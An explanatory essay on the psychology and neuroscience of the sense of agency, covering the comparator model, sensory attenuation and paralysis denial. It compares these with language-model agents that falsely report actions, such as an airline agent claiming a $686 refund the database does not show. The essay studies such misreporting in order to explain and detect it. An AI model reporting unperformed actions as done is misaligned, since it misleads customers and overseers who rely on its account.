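# How an agent can know that it acted: perceptual feedback, the sense of agency and AI self-reports

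## The steps from intending an action to reporting it

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Someone who presses a switch and sees a lamp come on normally has this experience without noticing it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have learned much about it from cases where people feel they did something they did not do, or feel they had no part in something they did. Engineers now see similar errors in language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a payment system or a calendar. An agent acts by writing requests that other software carries out, and afterwards it usually writes an account of what it did. Whether or not the software experiences anything, it can report an action it did not take or deny one it did.

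Blakeslee (2005), in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind*, describes the neuroscientist Anna Berti examining a stroke patient with anosognosia for hemiplegia, or unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. The patient's paralysed left arm rested in her lap. Berti asked whether she could raise it, and she said yes, but the arm did not move. Berti asked whether she was raising it now, and she again said yes. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, quotes a case report on another patient, CR, who would attempt the movement her examiners wanted and after a few seconds seem satisfied with how it went. Not all patients with the condition think they have moved. In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019), examiners told 29 such patients to grab an examiner's hand with the left hand; nine claimed to have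 done it, and thirteen acknowledged that they had not.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes the software case. An airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of the refund. In both this case and the patient's, the evidence was readily available. The patient's arm lay in plain view, and a single lookup would probably have exposed the missing refund.

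### From intention to report

In the lamp example, the person's intention is to light the room. An intention is the state that sets what the agent is trying to do. The brain then sends a command, the signal that should produce the action, to the muscles of a finger. Execution is what the body actually does in response, which here is pressing the switch. The effect is the change in the world that the execution causes, which here is the lamp lighting. Feedback is information about the execution or the effect that reaches the agent through a channel the command does not write to, such as pressure on the fingertip or light at the eye. The person then forms a belief ("I turned the lamp on") and may report it.

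The restriction on feedback matters because, if a command could write to the channel that confirms it, issuing the command would be enough to produce the confirmation. The confirmation would then provide no information about the world.

*So you think you can dance?* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) explains the standard model of how the brain predicts feedback while waiting for it, which psychologists adapted from engineering. When the brain creates a command, it also makes a duplicate, called the efference copy. A forward model uses this copy to predict the feedback that the command should produce. A comparator then compares the predicted feedback with the actual feedback, and the difference between them is the prediction error. Suppose you press a lamp's switch, but the bulb has blown. The efference copy is the duplicate of the signal to your finger, and the forward model uses it to predict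 a click and then light. The click arrives but the light does not, so the comparator registers an error only for the light. This is a good reason to conclude that your finger pressed the switch and the lamp failed.

Moore explains that a system that relies on feedback alone is slow to correct its mistakes, while a prediction lets it adjust a movement before the movement has gone wrong. But the system makes the prediction before it executes the movement, so the prediction exists even if no execution follows.

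In software, one can print a forward model's prediction beside what happened, which makes it easy to see where they differ. In one household task in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the action was to take a bottle of soap out of a bin. The model predicted that the agent would pick it up, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes a game of Pacman in which the ghost catches the player on the seventeenth action, but the forward model had predicted seven further states that never occurred. An agent that reported on the game from these predictions would describe moves that never happened.

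For Berti's patient, the first step to fail was execution. Whatever command her brain issued, her arm did not move. But many paralysed people know that they are paralysed, so a second fault must explain why she did not. Researchers disagree about where that fault lies. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou set out three proposals: the patient forms no intention to move, so the comparator gets no prediction of a movement; the feedback is missing; or the comparator itself is damaged.

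The step at which the airline agent failed is harder to identify. The empty database shows that there was no effect, but not whether the model never wrote a request, the booking system refused one, or the system accepted one and then did nothing with it.

### How a language-model agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. With a refund to make, the loop runs like this:

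1. The harness gives the model a context, which is one long sequence of text. It holds the instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message.
2. The model continues the text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, for example `refund(order="A17", amount=40.00)`.
3. The harness recognises the call, pauses the model and runs the request, in this case by passing it to a payment system.
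4. The harness adds whatever comes back to the context as more text. This is the tool result, perhaps just the words "request accepted".
5. The model continues from the whole sequence, its own earlier words included. It writes either another call or a message to the customer.

The loop in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five rounds of tool calls and ended the turn at the first message without a call. If the model writes "Reminder set" without making a call, the harness therefore runs nothing and delivers the sentence to the user as the final answer. The paper labels such a sentence a false action claim.

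Their experiment also shows that a tool result alone is weak evidence that an action took effect. They replaced every tool with a stand-in that returned a prepared answer, so that nothing would reach the outside world. Even when a model called the reminder tool correctly, no reminder was created. This is sensible practice for a benchmark, but it means that a model could receive the same text from a working scheduler and from a dummy.

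In the body, motor nerve fibres carry commands to the muscles, and separate sensory fibres carry signals back from the skin, muscles and joints. When a dancer steps forward, to use Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's example, sensors in the foot and leg detect the step. The floor has to press on the sole to set off its pressure sensors, so the dancer cannot set them off just by deciding to step.

In the agent, outgoing commands and incoming feedback end up in one stream of text, which contains the model's plan, its call, the tool result and the model's remarks about the result. The harness inserts labels to mark who wrote each part. A tool result still counts as feedback because the harness writes it, not the model. But the model's guess about what the payment system will return may differ from the actual result by little more than a label. In a body, anatomy keeps the two routes apart, while the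 agent relies on the harness to label the text correctly and on the model to give the labels proper weight.

One advantage over a nervous system is that the call stays in the context word for word, which gives the agent a lasting record of its command, at least until the harness shortens the context to save space. This record is something like an efference copy that does not fade. However, the basic loop does not require the model to predict a result before it arrives, and no component compares the expected result with the actual one and flags a difference. Any comparison would have to happen inside the model as it writes the next words.

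### False claims and false denials

A false claim of action is believing or reporting that you did something you did not do. In Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's everyday example, someone means to email their boss before the weekend and feels certain of having done so, but learns at the start of the next week that the email never went out. A false denial of action is failing to recognise, or disowning, something you did do. Moore quotes a patient with schizophrenia who described picking up a pen and said of the fingers that held it, "What they do is nothing to do with me." The patient accepts that the hand is their own and that it moved, and denies only having controlled it, so a person can be right about one step and wrong about the next.

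The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can also differ. Someone alone in a room may cause a result they did not expect, feel no control over it, and still conclude that they must have done it because nobody else was there. For a language-model agent, only the judgement has an obvious counterpart. Here "belief" can mean just whatever in the model and its context makes it write "the refund has gone through" and not "the refund failed".

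False success is a kind of false claim in which an agent reports that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows it is not. The $686 refund is an example. An agent makes a false claim without false success if it sends a refund properly but says it first checked the returns policy, which it never opened.

False denials are harder to find in software. The nearest case may be in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests embodied agents, meaning models that steer a body through a physical or simulated space. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the goal in 399 episodes. In 201 of them it never reported finishing, and mostly kept issuing navigation commands. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed this way in only 4 episodes. "Denial" may be too strong a word, because the agent may have missed its success, or registered it and failed to act on it, and its movements alone do not show which. Either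 way there is a practical risk, since an agent that sends a refund and does not recognise having sent it is liable to send another.

To catch either error, an observer needs to check what happened independently of the agent's own account. *From Language to Action* (2026) does this for a simulated robot. The experimenters took the true outcome from the simulation engine after the agent had called a tool to end the task, recorded separately whether the model believed it had succeeded, and tabulated one against the other. The model makes a false claim when it believes it succeeded but did not, and the closest the table comes to a false denial is when the model succeeded but did not believe it had.

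### A refund of $40

Suppose a shop's agent is told to refund $40 to a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. It has a refund tool, and the payment system keeps a ledger. When the agent finishes, the world may be in any of five states.

| State of the world | Command | Execution | Effect for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call never made | None | None | $0 |
| Call rejected | One call | The payment system refuses it, perhaps over a wrong order number | $0 |
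| Call acknowledged but not applied | One call | The payment system replies "request accepted" and never moves the money | $0 |
| Refund applied | One call | The payment system moves the money | $40 |
| Refund applied twice | Two calls, perhaps because the first reply got lost | The payment system moves the money both times | $80 |

Even when no AI is involved, people can be told that a refund has been processed and never receive it. *I'm a Million Miler, so why is American Airlines ignoring my $5,162 refund?* (Elliott, 2026) covers one traveller's complaint. The airline had told him that it had processed his refund for a duplicate ticket, but the money had not reached his card.

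The intention is the same in all five states: refund this customer $40, once. The agent formed it before making any call, and nothing that happened later altered it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, makes the consequence exact. Write S for the state of the world and I for the fact that the agent intended the refund. Then

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I).

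The agent intends the refund in all five states, so P(I | S) = 1 for each state and P(I) = 1. By Bayes' rule, P(S | I) = P(S), so knowing that it intended the refund doesn't help the agent tell which state it is in.

An agent that reports an action from its intention alone may usually be right, which is part of the problem. Suppose 95 of every 100 refunds go through. The agent writes "I've refunded your $40" every time and is right 95 times. The other five customers get the same message, with nothing in it to show that their refunds failed.

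If the context contains no call, the agent can tell that it never made one. If the payment system rejected the call, the tool result is normally an error message. But the context can contain the same call and the same "request accepted" message whether the system applied the refund or only acknowledged the request. To find out which happened, the agent needs a read-back, a new observation of the environment made after an action to check whether it took effect. Here, the agent would request the list of refunds that the ledger shows against the order.

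## How the comparator model decides that an action was one's own

In the refund example, no component of the agent compares the result with what was expected. Neuroscientists have argued since 1950 that the brain has a component that does this. They first proposed it to explain why the world looks steady while the eyes move, and over about fifty years the idea developed into a theory of how people recognise their own actions.

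### From steady vision to the sense of agency

When your eye turns, the image of the room slides across the retina. It would slide the same way if your eye stayed still and the room moved in the opposite direction, so the brain cannot tell which happened from the retinal signal alone. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed a solution, the reafference principle. Reafference is sensory input that results from an animal's own movement, and exafference is input that results from a change in the outside world. *Sense of agency for movements* (Christensen and Grünbaum, 2018) describes the mechanism as arithmetic. The brain keeps a copy of the outgoing command, with the opposite sign to the incoming signal, and adds the two. If they are equal in size, the sum is zero and the animal perceives no motion, while any remainder must come from the outside world.

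Roger Sperry independently proposed a similar idea in the same year and called his signal a corollary discharge. Many writers now use "corollary discharge" and "efference copy" interchangeably. Strictly, von Holst's efference copy has to cancel the input exactly, whereas a corollary discharge may only adjust how the brain processes it.

Donald MacKay objected in 1966 that cancelling the feedback exactly would require implausible accuracy. He and Mittelstaedt later argued that the brain has to evaluate the feedback rather than remove it. For example, when you run a finger along a smooth table, you still feel the table, and you feel that it is stationary.

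The idea reached the study of agency through psychiatry. In 1978 Irwin Feinberg suggested that a fault in this kind of monitoring might leave people with schizophrenia unable to tell their own movements from externally caused ones, and Chris Frith developed a related theory from 1987. Meanwhile, researchers studying motor learning were building mathematical models of how a brain could predict the results of its commands. In 2000 Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert combined these two lines of work to explain disorders of awareness and control, and their account became the standard comparator model. According to Christensen and Grünbaum, a 2005 paper by Patrick Haggard was the first to use the model explicitly to explain the sense of agency.

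### The model step by step

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, use the example of picking up a cup. In their model, the reach goes roughly like this:

1. The goal, to grasp the cup, sets a desired state, such as a hand 30 cm in front of the body.
2. An inverse model works backwards from the desired state to a command that should bring it about.
3. The command goes to the muscles, while the forward model predicts the feedback from the efference copy.
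4. The arm moves, and vision, touch and the sense of limb position return the actual feedback.
5. Comparators check the desired, predicted and actual states against one another.

Write x for the current state of the body and its surroundings, u for the command and f for the forward model. The predicted feedback is

ŷ = f(x, u)

and, if y is the actual feedback, the prediction error is

e = y − ŷ.

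The feedback that the goal requires is y*. Suppose the command is slightly too weak, and the reach is too quick to correct on the way. The forward model predicts that the hand will stop at 28 cm, and it does.

| Comparison | Result | Usual role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Desired with predicted | y* − ŷ = 30 − 28 = 2 cm | Corrects a command before feedback arrives |
| Predicted with actual | y − ŷ = 28 − 28 = 0 cm | Separates one's own movement from outside causes |
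| Desired with actual | y* − y = 30 − 28 = 2 cm | Improves later commands through learning |

The sense of agency comes from comparing predicted with actual feedback. In this example, your hand misses the cup but moves as predicted, so the movement should still feel like your own. If somebody bumps your elbow and your hand stops at 24 cm, the prediction error is −4 cm and you should feel that something interfered. *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) gives the strictest form of the rule, which is that the sense of agency arises when, and only when, the comparator detects a match.

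### How large an error is too large?

Real feedback is noisy, so the error is almost never exactly zero. Bayes' rule gives a way to turn an error of any size into a probability. The numbers here are invented to show how it works. Suppose that, before you check, an event is equally likely to be your own doing or someone else's. When you cause it, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When something else causes it, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 3, because the forward model had no information about the cause. Dividing the first probability density by the second gives

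R = 3 × exp(−4e²/9)

and, with even prior odds,

P(own | e) = R / (1 + R).

An error of 0.5 gives R ≈ 2.68 and a probability of about 0.73 that the event was your own. An error of 3 gives R ≈ 0.055 and a probability of about 0.05. The two explanations are equally likely at an error of about 1.57.

Even a perfect match gives only a 0.75 probability that you caused the event, because an outside cause sometimes produces the predicted feedback by chance. The probability also depends on the prior. If nine in ten such events have outside causes, a perfect match gives a probability of only 0.25.

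### When the prediction takes the place of the feedback

Now suppose that a fault sends the prediction into the comparator's feedback input. The comparator receives the same signal twice, and

e = ŷ − ŷ = 0.

The error is zero whether the hand reached the cup, hit the table or never moved. With even prior odds, the agent in the Bayesian example would put the probability that it acted at 0.75 in each case, which is the highest value any error can give. The comparator does its subtraction correctly, so testing it alone would not expose the fault. An observer would have to change what happens in the world and see whether the error changes too.

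Replacing only part of the feedback with the prediction can distort the result nearly as much as replacing all of it. In the model, the brain already combines prediction and feedback to estimate where the body is. If the comparator received this estimate instead of the raw feedback, and the estimate gave the prediction a weight w, the error e would shrink to (1 − w)e. With w = 0.9, a true error of 3 would register as 0.3, and the probability of having acted would rise from 0.05 to 0.74.

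Some evidence suggests that people's awareness of movement relies on prediction in this way. Blakemore and colleagues cite Benjamin Libet's finding that people report that a movement began about 80 milliseconds before it actually did, when there could be no feedback from it. They propose that people are normally aware of the predicted consequences of their movements and have only limited awareness of the actual ones. This works well as long as the predictions are correct. Some explanations of why people can be unaware of their own paralysis start from cases where the predictions are wrong.

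### Tickling and force matching

Much of the evidence that the brain predicts how the body's movements will feel comes from sensory attenuation, the tendency for a touch to feel weaker when you cause it yourself. Sensory attenuation is the usual explanation for why people can't tickle themselves.

In a 1999 experiment by Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand, and a second arm, tipped with foam, stroked the right palm in response. The experimenters inserted delays of 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds between the movement and the touch. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the touch felt. The comparator model explains this well. The forward model does not predict the delay, so a later touch produces a larger error and the prediction cancels less of the sensation.

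Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues introduced a related test, force matching, in 2003. A device presses on a participant's finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. People press too hard. They are much more accurate when they control the device with a joystick, which removes the usual link between pressing and feeling the pressure. Suppose self-made pressure feels 20% weaker than the same pressure from outside. To match 2 newtons, you would have to press with 2.5. If two people took turns trying to match the force they had just felt, the force would grow by a quarter each turn and almost sixfold in eight turns. The force did escalate roughly this way between pairs of participants in Shergill's experiment.

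These results support the idea that the brain predicts the sensations that a person's actions cause, but they are weaker evidence about the sense of agency. None of the participants in the tickling experiment noticed the delays, although the resulting mismatch changed how the touch felt. Attenuation can therefore vary while people's beliefs about what they are doing stay the same.

Brain recordings support the same conclusion. When people cause a tone themselves, two parts of the brain's electrical response shrink: a dip about 100 milliseconds after the tone and a peak at about 200. Christensen and Grünbaum describe a 2016 study by Timm and colleagues in which only the shrinking of the peak was related to whether people felt they had produced the tone.

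Christensen and Grünbaum also object that a better match attenuates the sensation but should strengthen the sense of agency, so the model would need an extra component to invert the signal. This objection seems less serious, because the Bayesian formula above already turns a small error into a high probability. The same error signal could weaken a sensation and raise confidence that the action was one's own. Still, the objection shows that researchers can't simply infer agency from the strength of a sensation.

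Cancellation also may not fully explain attenuation. In *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) review evidence that general expectations and interpretation after the event may contribute in some tasks. They still consider attenuation a good example of prediction changing perception, but warn against treating it as a specific marker of a single process.

It is also unclear where the efference copy comes from. A magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex, the area that sends commands to the muscles, can make a muscle twitch. In a 2003 experiment, Chronicle and Glover used such twitches to move a needle against the skin, and found that they did not weaken the tickle the way voluntary movements do. Christensen and Grünbaum infer that the efference copy comes from an earlier stage, perhaps from the goal, before the final command exists. If so, the brain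 could predict a movement without ever sending the command for it.

### Is a match enough?

In 2005 Sato and Yasuda directly tested the model's account of agency. Participants learned which tone each of two buttons produced, then rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which they had produced the tone they heard. According to Carruthers, everyone answered 100 when the expected tone came at the expected time, and ratings fell when the experimenters changed or delayed the tone.

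In a second experiment, the computer sometimes played the tone by itself, timed to each participant's average reaction time. Participants who happened to press at that moment tended to believe, wrongly, that they had caused the tone, as the model predicts when the match is coincidental.

Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, in *A match does not make a sense*, accept that matches accompany a sense of agency in adults, but deny that a match is enough to produce one. A comparator can establish at most that a prediction equals an observation. The sense of agency has a richer content, something like "my action caused this event", which includes a cause and an owner. They borrow the example of an industrial machine that can sort nuts from bolts without a concept of either. Likewise, a comparator might sort signals into two groups correctly with nothing to mark one group as "mine". Adults may infer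 agency from a match so readily that experiments on adults never show the inference missing, but researchers can't assume that infants or robots make it.

The Bayesian example supports them. It needed two labelled categories, "own" and "external", and a distribution of errors for each, none of which came from the comparator. Without that knowledge, an error of 0.5 can't be used to tell whether an action was one's own. In a simpler case, someone who sits still expects no movement and feels none, so the prediction matches the feedback perfectly even though the person hasn't acted.

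*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) agrees that successful prediction is not enough, but looks for the missing factor in how the action unfolds. It draws on theories in which people feel agency while they overcome errors, as when someone crossing rocky ground keeps adjusting their steps. On this view, some error is part of feeling in control, as long as the person keeps reducing it.

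### Agency over movements without a comparison

Christensen and Grünbaum mainly object that researchers use one model for both narrow agency, the feeling of moving your own body, and broad agency, the feeling of controlling events outside it. When you turn a car key, a forward model might well predict the feel of your wrist turning from the motor command. It is harder to see how it could predict the sound of the engine, which depends on what the key is connected to and how long the engine takes to start.

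For narrow agency they offer a simpler explanation, the motor-signal model. You feel that you moved because your brain issued a command, and no comparison is necessary, though an error might weaken the feeling. *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* traces a similar view to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who held that the mind generates awareness of action independently of sensation from the body.

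To test the two models, Christensen and Grünbaum built a mechanical hand that could lift a participant's finger much as the participant would. If the sense of agency depends on a match, a well-timed passive lift should sometimes feel voluntary. In the first experiment, nine people each saw 400 lights. They had to lift a finger for green lights, about 80% of the total, and keep it still for yellow ones. The mechanical hand lifted the finger on half of the trials, and electrodes on the forearm recorded whether the muscle was active.

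The illusion did not appear. In 3,600 trials, participants claimed a movement they had not made only 13 times. They denied a movement they had made 104 times, although 59 of those denials came from one person. The false claims on yellow lights were more common when the device had not lifted the finger.

In a second experiment, with usable data from 14 people, participants prepared to lift one finger and sometimes had to switch to another at the last moment. The device could then lift the finger they had first prepared to move. Participants were still no more likely to mistake its movements for their own.

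Both models explain these results, but the results are less surprising on the motor-signal model. The evidence is modest, as Christensen and Grünbaum acknowledge, because the passive lifts may have been slightly mistimed. The yellow lights are also a problem, because if a participant successfully held still, the brain may have predicted no movement, and a passive lift would then be a mismatch on the comparator model too.

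If the motor-signal model is right, the feeling of having moved is weak evidence that the body moved. A command that never reaches the muscles would produce the same feeling as one that does, unless an error signal overrode it.

An easy choice of action can also strengthen the feeling of control, before any feedback exists to compare. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes experiments in which an arrow flashed too briefly for participants to notice, just before a visible arrow showed them which key to press. Pressing the key made a coloured patch appear. Participants felt more control over the colour when the hidden arrow had pointed the same way as their response, although the colours were equally predictable either way and so their actual control was the same. The effect remained when the experimenters changed the timing so that a matching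 hidden arrow slowed people down.

### Goals or predictions?

People usually predict that they will achieve their goals, so most experiments can't show whether the sense of agency depends on predictions or on goals. The reach that stopped at 28 cm is one of the rare cases that can. The comparator model implies a strong sense of agency because the movement went as predicted, whereas a goal-based model implies a weak one because the hand missed.

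Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, created such cases in two experiments with 16 participants each. Participants made quick straight strokes with a pen on a graphics tablet, aiming at a highlighted area on a screen. A cover hid the arm, and the cursor was invisible during the stroke. The area then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. After some of the trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

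If the sense of agency depends on prediction, ratings should be high after true feedback, including a red signal after a real miss. If it depends on goals, ratings should be high whenever the area turns green. Ratings followed the colour. In the first experiment, the coefficient for green against red was 10.41, while that for true against false feedback was −1.87, slightly opposite to what the comparator model predicts. The data were about 10^116 times more probable under the goal model than under the comparator model, a ratio known as the Bayes factor.

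That figure overstates how settled the matter is. The analysis allowed participants to differ in their average ratings but not in how strongly the colour affected them, which gives many trials from a few people a lot of weight. More importantly, it is unclear whether participants' brains had predicted the misses. If a forward model doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hit, it predicts green for both, and the two models no longer make different predictions.

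Schreiner and colleagues anticipated this and included wider misses in their second experiment. Goals again affected ratings more than predictions did, and a separate analysis found strong evidence that the distance of a miss did not affect ratings. They argue that predictions too vague to detect such misses would be of little use for judging control. But they did not ask participants whether they thought they had missed. They checked only indirectly, by looking for slower responses after errors, and found none. They suggest that errors may have been too common to slow people down, since participants missed on 69% of trials in the first experiment and 76% in the second. They also acknowledge that green was a positive outcome as well as the goal, so people might have been taking credit for success.

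If goals do drive the feeling of agency, people will sometimes feel responsible for results they wanted but didn't cause, because comparing a result with a goal can show that the goal was met but not who met it. The participants who missed and saw green made this mistake when they felt responsible for an outcome that the experimenters had arranged.

In other experiments, people's sense of control depended more on movement than on success. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2007 study by Metcalfe and Greene in which participants steered a cursor towards falling targets. The experimenters sometimes disturbed the cursor or registered hits that had not happened. Participants' ratings of control depended more on how well the cursor followed the hand than on the number of hits. Unlike Schreiner's participants,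 they could watch the cursor as they moved, which may explain much of the difference in results.

Charalampaki and colleagues tested 40 people in a partly virtual ball-throwing game. They altered either the displayed arm movement or the flight of the ball, and asked participants which of two throws they had controlled more and how confident they were. How closely participants' confidence tracked their accuracy in the arm trials did not correlate with how closely it did in the ball trials. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits Christensen and Grünbaum's suspicion that bodily and external agency depend on partly separate processes.

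### Carruthers's defence, and what survives

Carruthers defends the comparator model chiefly against the charge that people can feel agency without using feedback. In one experiment behind this charge, participants drew a line with their hand hidden while a screen showed the line at a false angle. They corrected for the distortion on every trial, but could report it only when it reached 15 degrees or more. Critics concluded that actual feedback hardly matters to the sense of agency. Carruthers replies that the participants must have been using the feedback, or they could not have corrected their movements. The model requires the brain to compare feedback with a prediction, but the person need not notice either.

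He admits that the defence leaves the model with no principle for deciding which sense should count. In some experiments a visual match seems to be enough for a sense of agency, while in Sato and Yasuda's a wrong tone lowered it even though everything looked normal. To explain why people can feel control over movements someone else makes, he also has to allow that the comparator sometimes treats another signal, such as an instruction the person has just heard, as a prediction. This is close to the substitution fault described above, with the wrong signal taking the place of the prediction.

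The main rival model Carruthers considers gives each source of evidence a weight that varies with the situation. He admits that it fits the data more naturally, but argues that it can fit almost any result unless its supporters say in advance how the weights are set. He prefers the comparator model because observations could prove it wrong. That was a reasonable preference in 2010, since a testable model is worth testing, but testability is not evidence that the model is true. Schreiner and colleagues now make a similar complaint about the comparator model, because its defenders can always say that the predictions were too imprecise to matter.

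The model is best supported as an account of motor control. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept that a large body of evidence supports it in that role, though they reject it as a full explanation of agency. It also still explains well why unexpected delays and distortions usually make people feel less in control. Carruthers's strict rule is less well supported, because people can feel responsible for results they did not produce and a match does not identify a cause. Nezu and colleagues still describe the model as one of the most influential theories of agency, but they treat its error signal as one source of evidence that the brain combines with context, beliefs and the outcome.

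## When the intended movement is taken for the actual one

If people are aware mainly of the movement they predicted, they should feel that they moved even when they didn't, unless something corrects the prediction. Researchers have caused this error in healthy people by numbing an arm, and in surgical patients by stimulating the brain. Strokes can also cause it, as in Anna Berti's patient, who said she was raising her paralysed arm.

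At least three different faults could leave such a prediction uncorrected, and they call for different remedies.

| Fault | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | No signal about the limb reaches the brain | Another source of feedback, such as sight |
| Outweighed feedback | The signal arrives, but the brain trusts the prediction more | A stronger signal or a weaker prediction |
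| Failed comparison | The brain has both the prediction and the signal, but does not register that they differ | A judgement that does not need the comparison |

Suppose you predict that your arm will rise 30 cm, but your eyes show that it has not moved. If your brain averages the two and gives the prediction nine times as much weight as the visual feedback, it will conclude that the arm rose 27 cm.

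### Correcting a movement without noticing

Healthy people often make a mild version of this error. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked 13 people to trace lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line as a computer drew it. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants kept the visible line straight by steering the hand the other way. But when asked which way the hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 also got the direction wrong. In a second session they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed and again did poorly, so the problem was not just a lack of words for what they felt.

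Such corrections depend on feedback, as Carruthers argued about a similar experiment. The participants intended a straight line and saw one, and they seem to have given little weight to the feedback from their arm. However, the experiment can't show how much the intention contributed, because the sight of a straight line is also feedback and might have outweighed the feel of the arm whatever the person intended.

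*Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) reviews similar results. In one experiment, the joystick movement needed to push a cursor 20 cm varied from 6 to 24 cm between sessions, and none of the 13 participants noticed. In another, people unknowingly curved a reach to follow a target that had jumped. They could reproduce the curve well afterwards, so the brain had kept a record of the actual path.

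People notice when a correction fails. If a force suddenly pushes the hand off course, they miss the target and become aware of the disturbance, but if the same force builds up gradually, they keep reaching the target and never notice. Carota and colleagues conclude that people are aware mainly of what they are trying to do, as long as they achieve it. This conclusion fits the tracing experiment, but it can't explain why someone would fail to notice that an arm had not moved at all.

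### A hand that neither moves nor feels

Gandevia, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand*, removed the feedback by inflating a cuff around the upper arm of six volunteers until the hand was paralysed and had lost all sensation except pain from a pinch. The volunteers then tried to flex or extend the wrist, and used the free hand to set a pointer to where the wrist seemed to be. Although the hand stayed still, the wrist seemed to shift in the intended direction, by an average of 21 degrees when they tried to flex it and about 30 degrees when they tried to extend it.

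The same volunteers had also pushed against a fixed frame before the cuff took effect. The hand could not turn then either, but it still had feeling, and the apparent shifts were only about 2 and 5 degrees. So a command can change where the hand seems to be, but feedback normally keeps that change small.

*Phantom hands*, by Walsh, Gandevia and Taylor, describes a follow-up experiment in which volunteers felt the hand move continuously. It seemed to move further when they tried for longer, and further and faster when they tried harder. The brain apparently uses the size and duration of the command to work out where the hand should have got to.

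This is limited evidence about belief, because the pointer recorded only where the hand seemed to be. Someone who has worn a tight cuff for half an hour can feel the wrist bend while knowing that it can't. The illusion also may not be universal. A 1975 study had suggested that trying to move a paralysed limb produces no feeling of movement.

The patient GL has lost the sense of touch and limb position, so she gets no bodily feedback when she moves. According to Carota and colleagues, when she bent her index finger she knew that she was moving it but could not tell whether it was moving as she had planned. They also imagine a device that secretly blocks a healthy person's hand just as it starts to move. For at least 70 milliseconds, while the brain processes the feedback, that person would be aware of a movement that was not happening. If the device blocked GL's hand out of her sight, she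 would presumably have no feedback to correct the mistake.

### Stimulating the brain directly

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the cortex to find areas they should avoid damaging. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, used this technique with seven patients. A weak current to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made them want to move. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one patient who wanted to lick his lips at the lower current and said at the higher one, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

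Stimulating the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, had the opposite result. The patients' limbs and mouths moved, but the patients firmly denied it. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, then told the surgeons he had felt nothing.

According to Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, Desmurget suggested that the stronger parietal current set off the brain's own simulation of the movement. That would explain the belief that the limb had moved, but not why feedback from the motionless limb, whose nerves were presumably working, failed to correct it. The current might have made the prediction strong enough to outweigh the feedback, or disrupted the comparison between the two. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

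The premotor denials are stranger. You easily notice when somebody else lifts your arm, even though you didn't predict the movement, so the lack of a prediction doesn't by itself explain why the patients missed theirs. The current probably also interfered with whatever makes feedback available to awareness.

A later experiment, reported in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, supports this. Patients undergoing awake surgery repeatedly turned a small handle with the thumb and index finger. They could not see the hand, and said "OK" each time they completed a turn without difficulty. In this version of the task, the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex in four patients and the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and joints, in four others. Stimulating either area stopped the hand, but only the patients stimulated in the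 premotor cortex were unaware that they had stopped. Because these patients were trying to move and had normal nerves in the arm, their unawareness is a better candidate for a failed comparison than anything in the 2009 study.

Researchers have not settled which area makes the prediction and which one checks it. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) produced feelings of movement by stimulating the motor and premotor cortex through the skull while a nerve block cut off signals to and from the limb. They used the parietal cortex only as a control site. Stimulation methods also differ in how far their effects spread through the brain, so it is too early to assign one role to each of the two areas.

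### Paralysed patients who say they have moved

Anosognosia for hemiplegia usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyzes the left side of the body. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives estimates that it affects from 20% to 58% of stroke patients, depending partly on how soon after the stroke doctors ask. Patients often recover awareness within three months.

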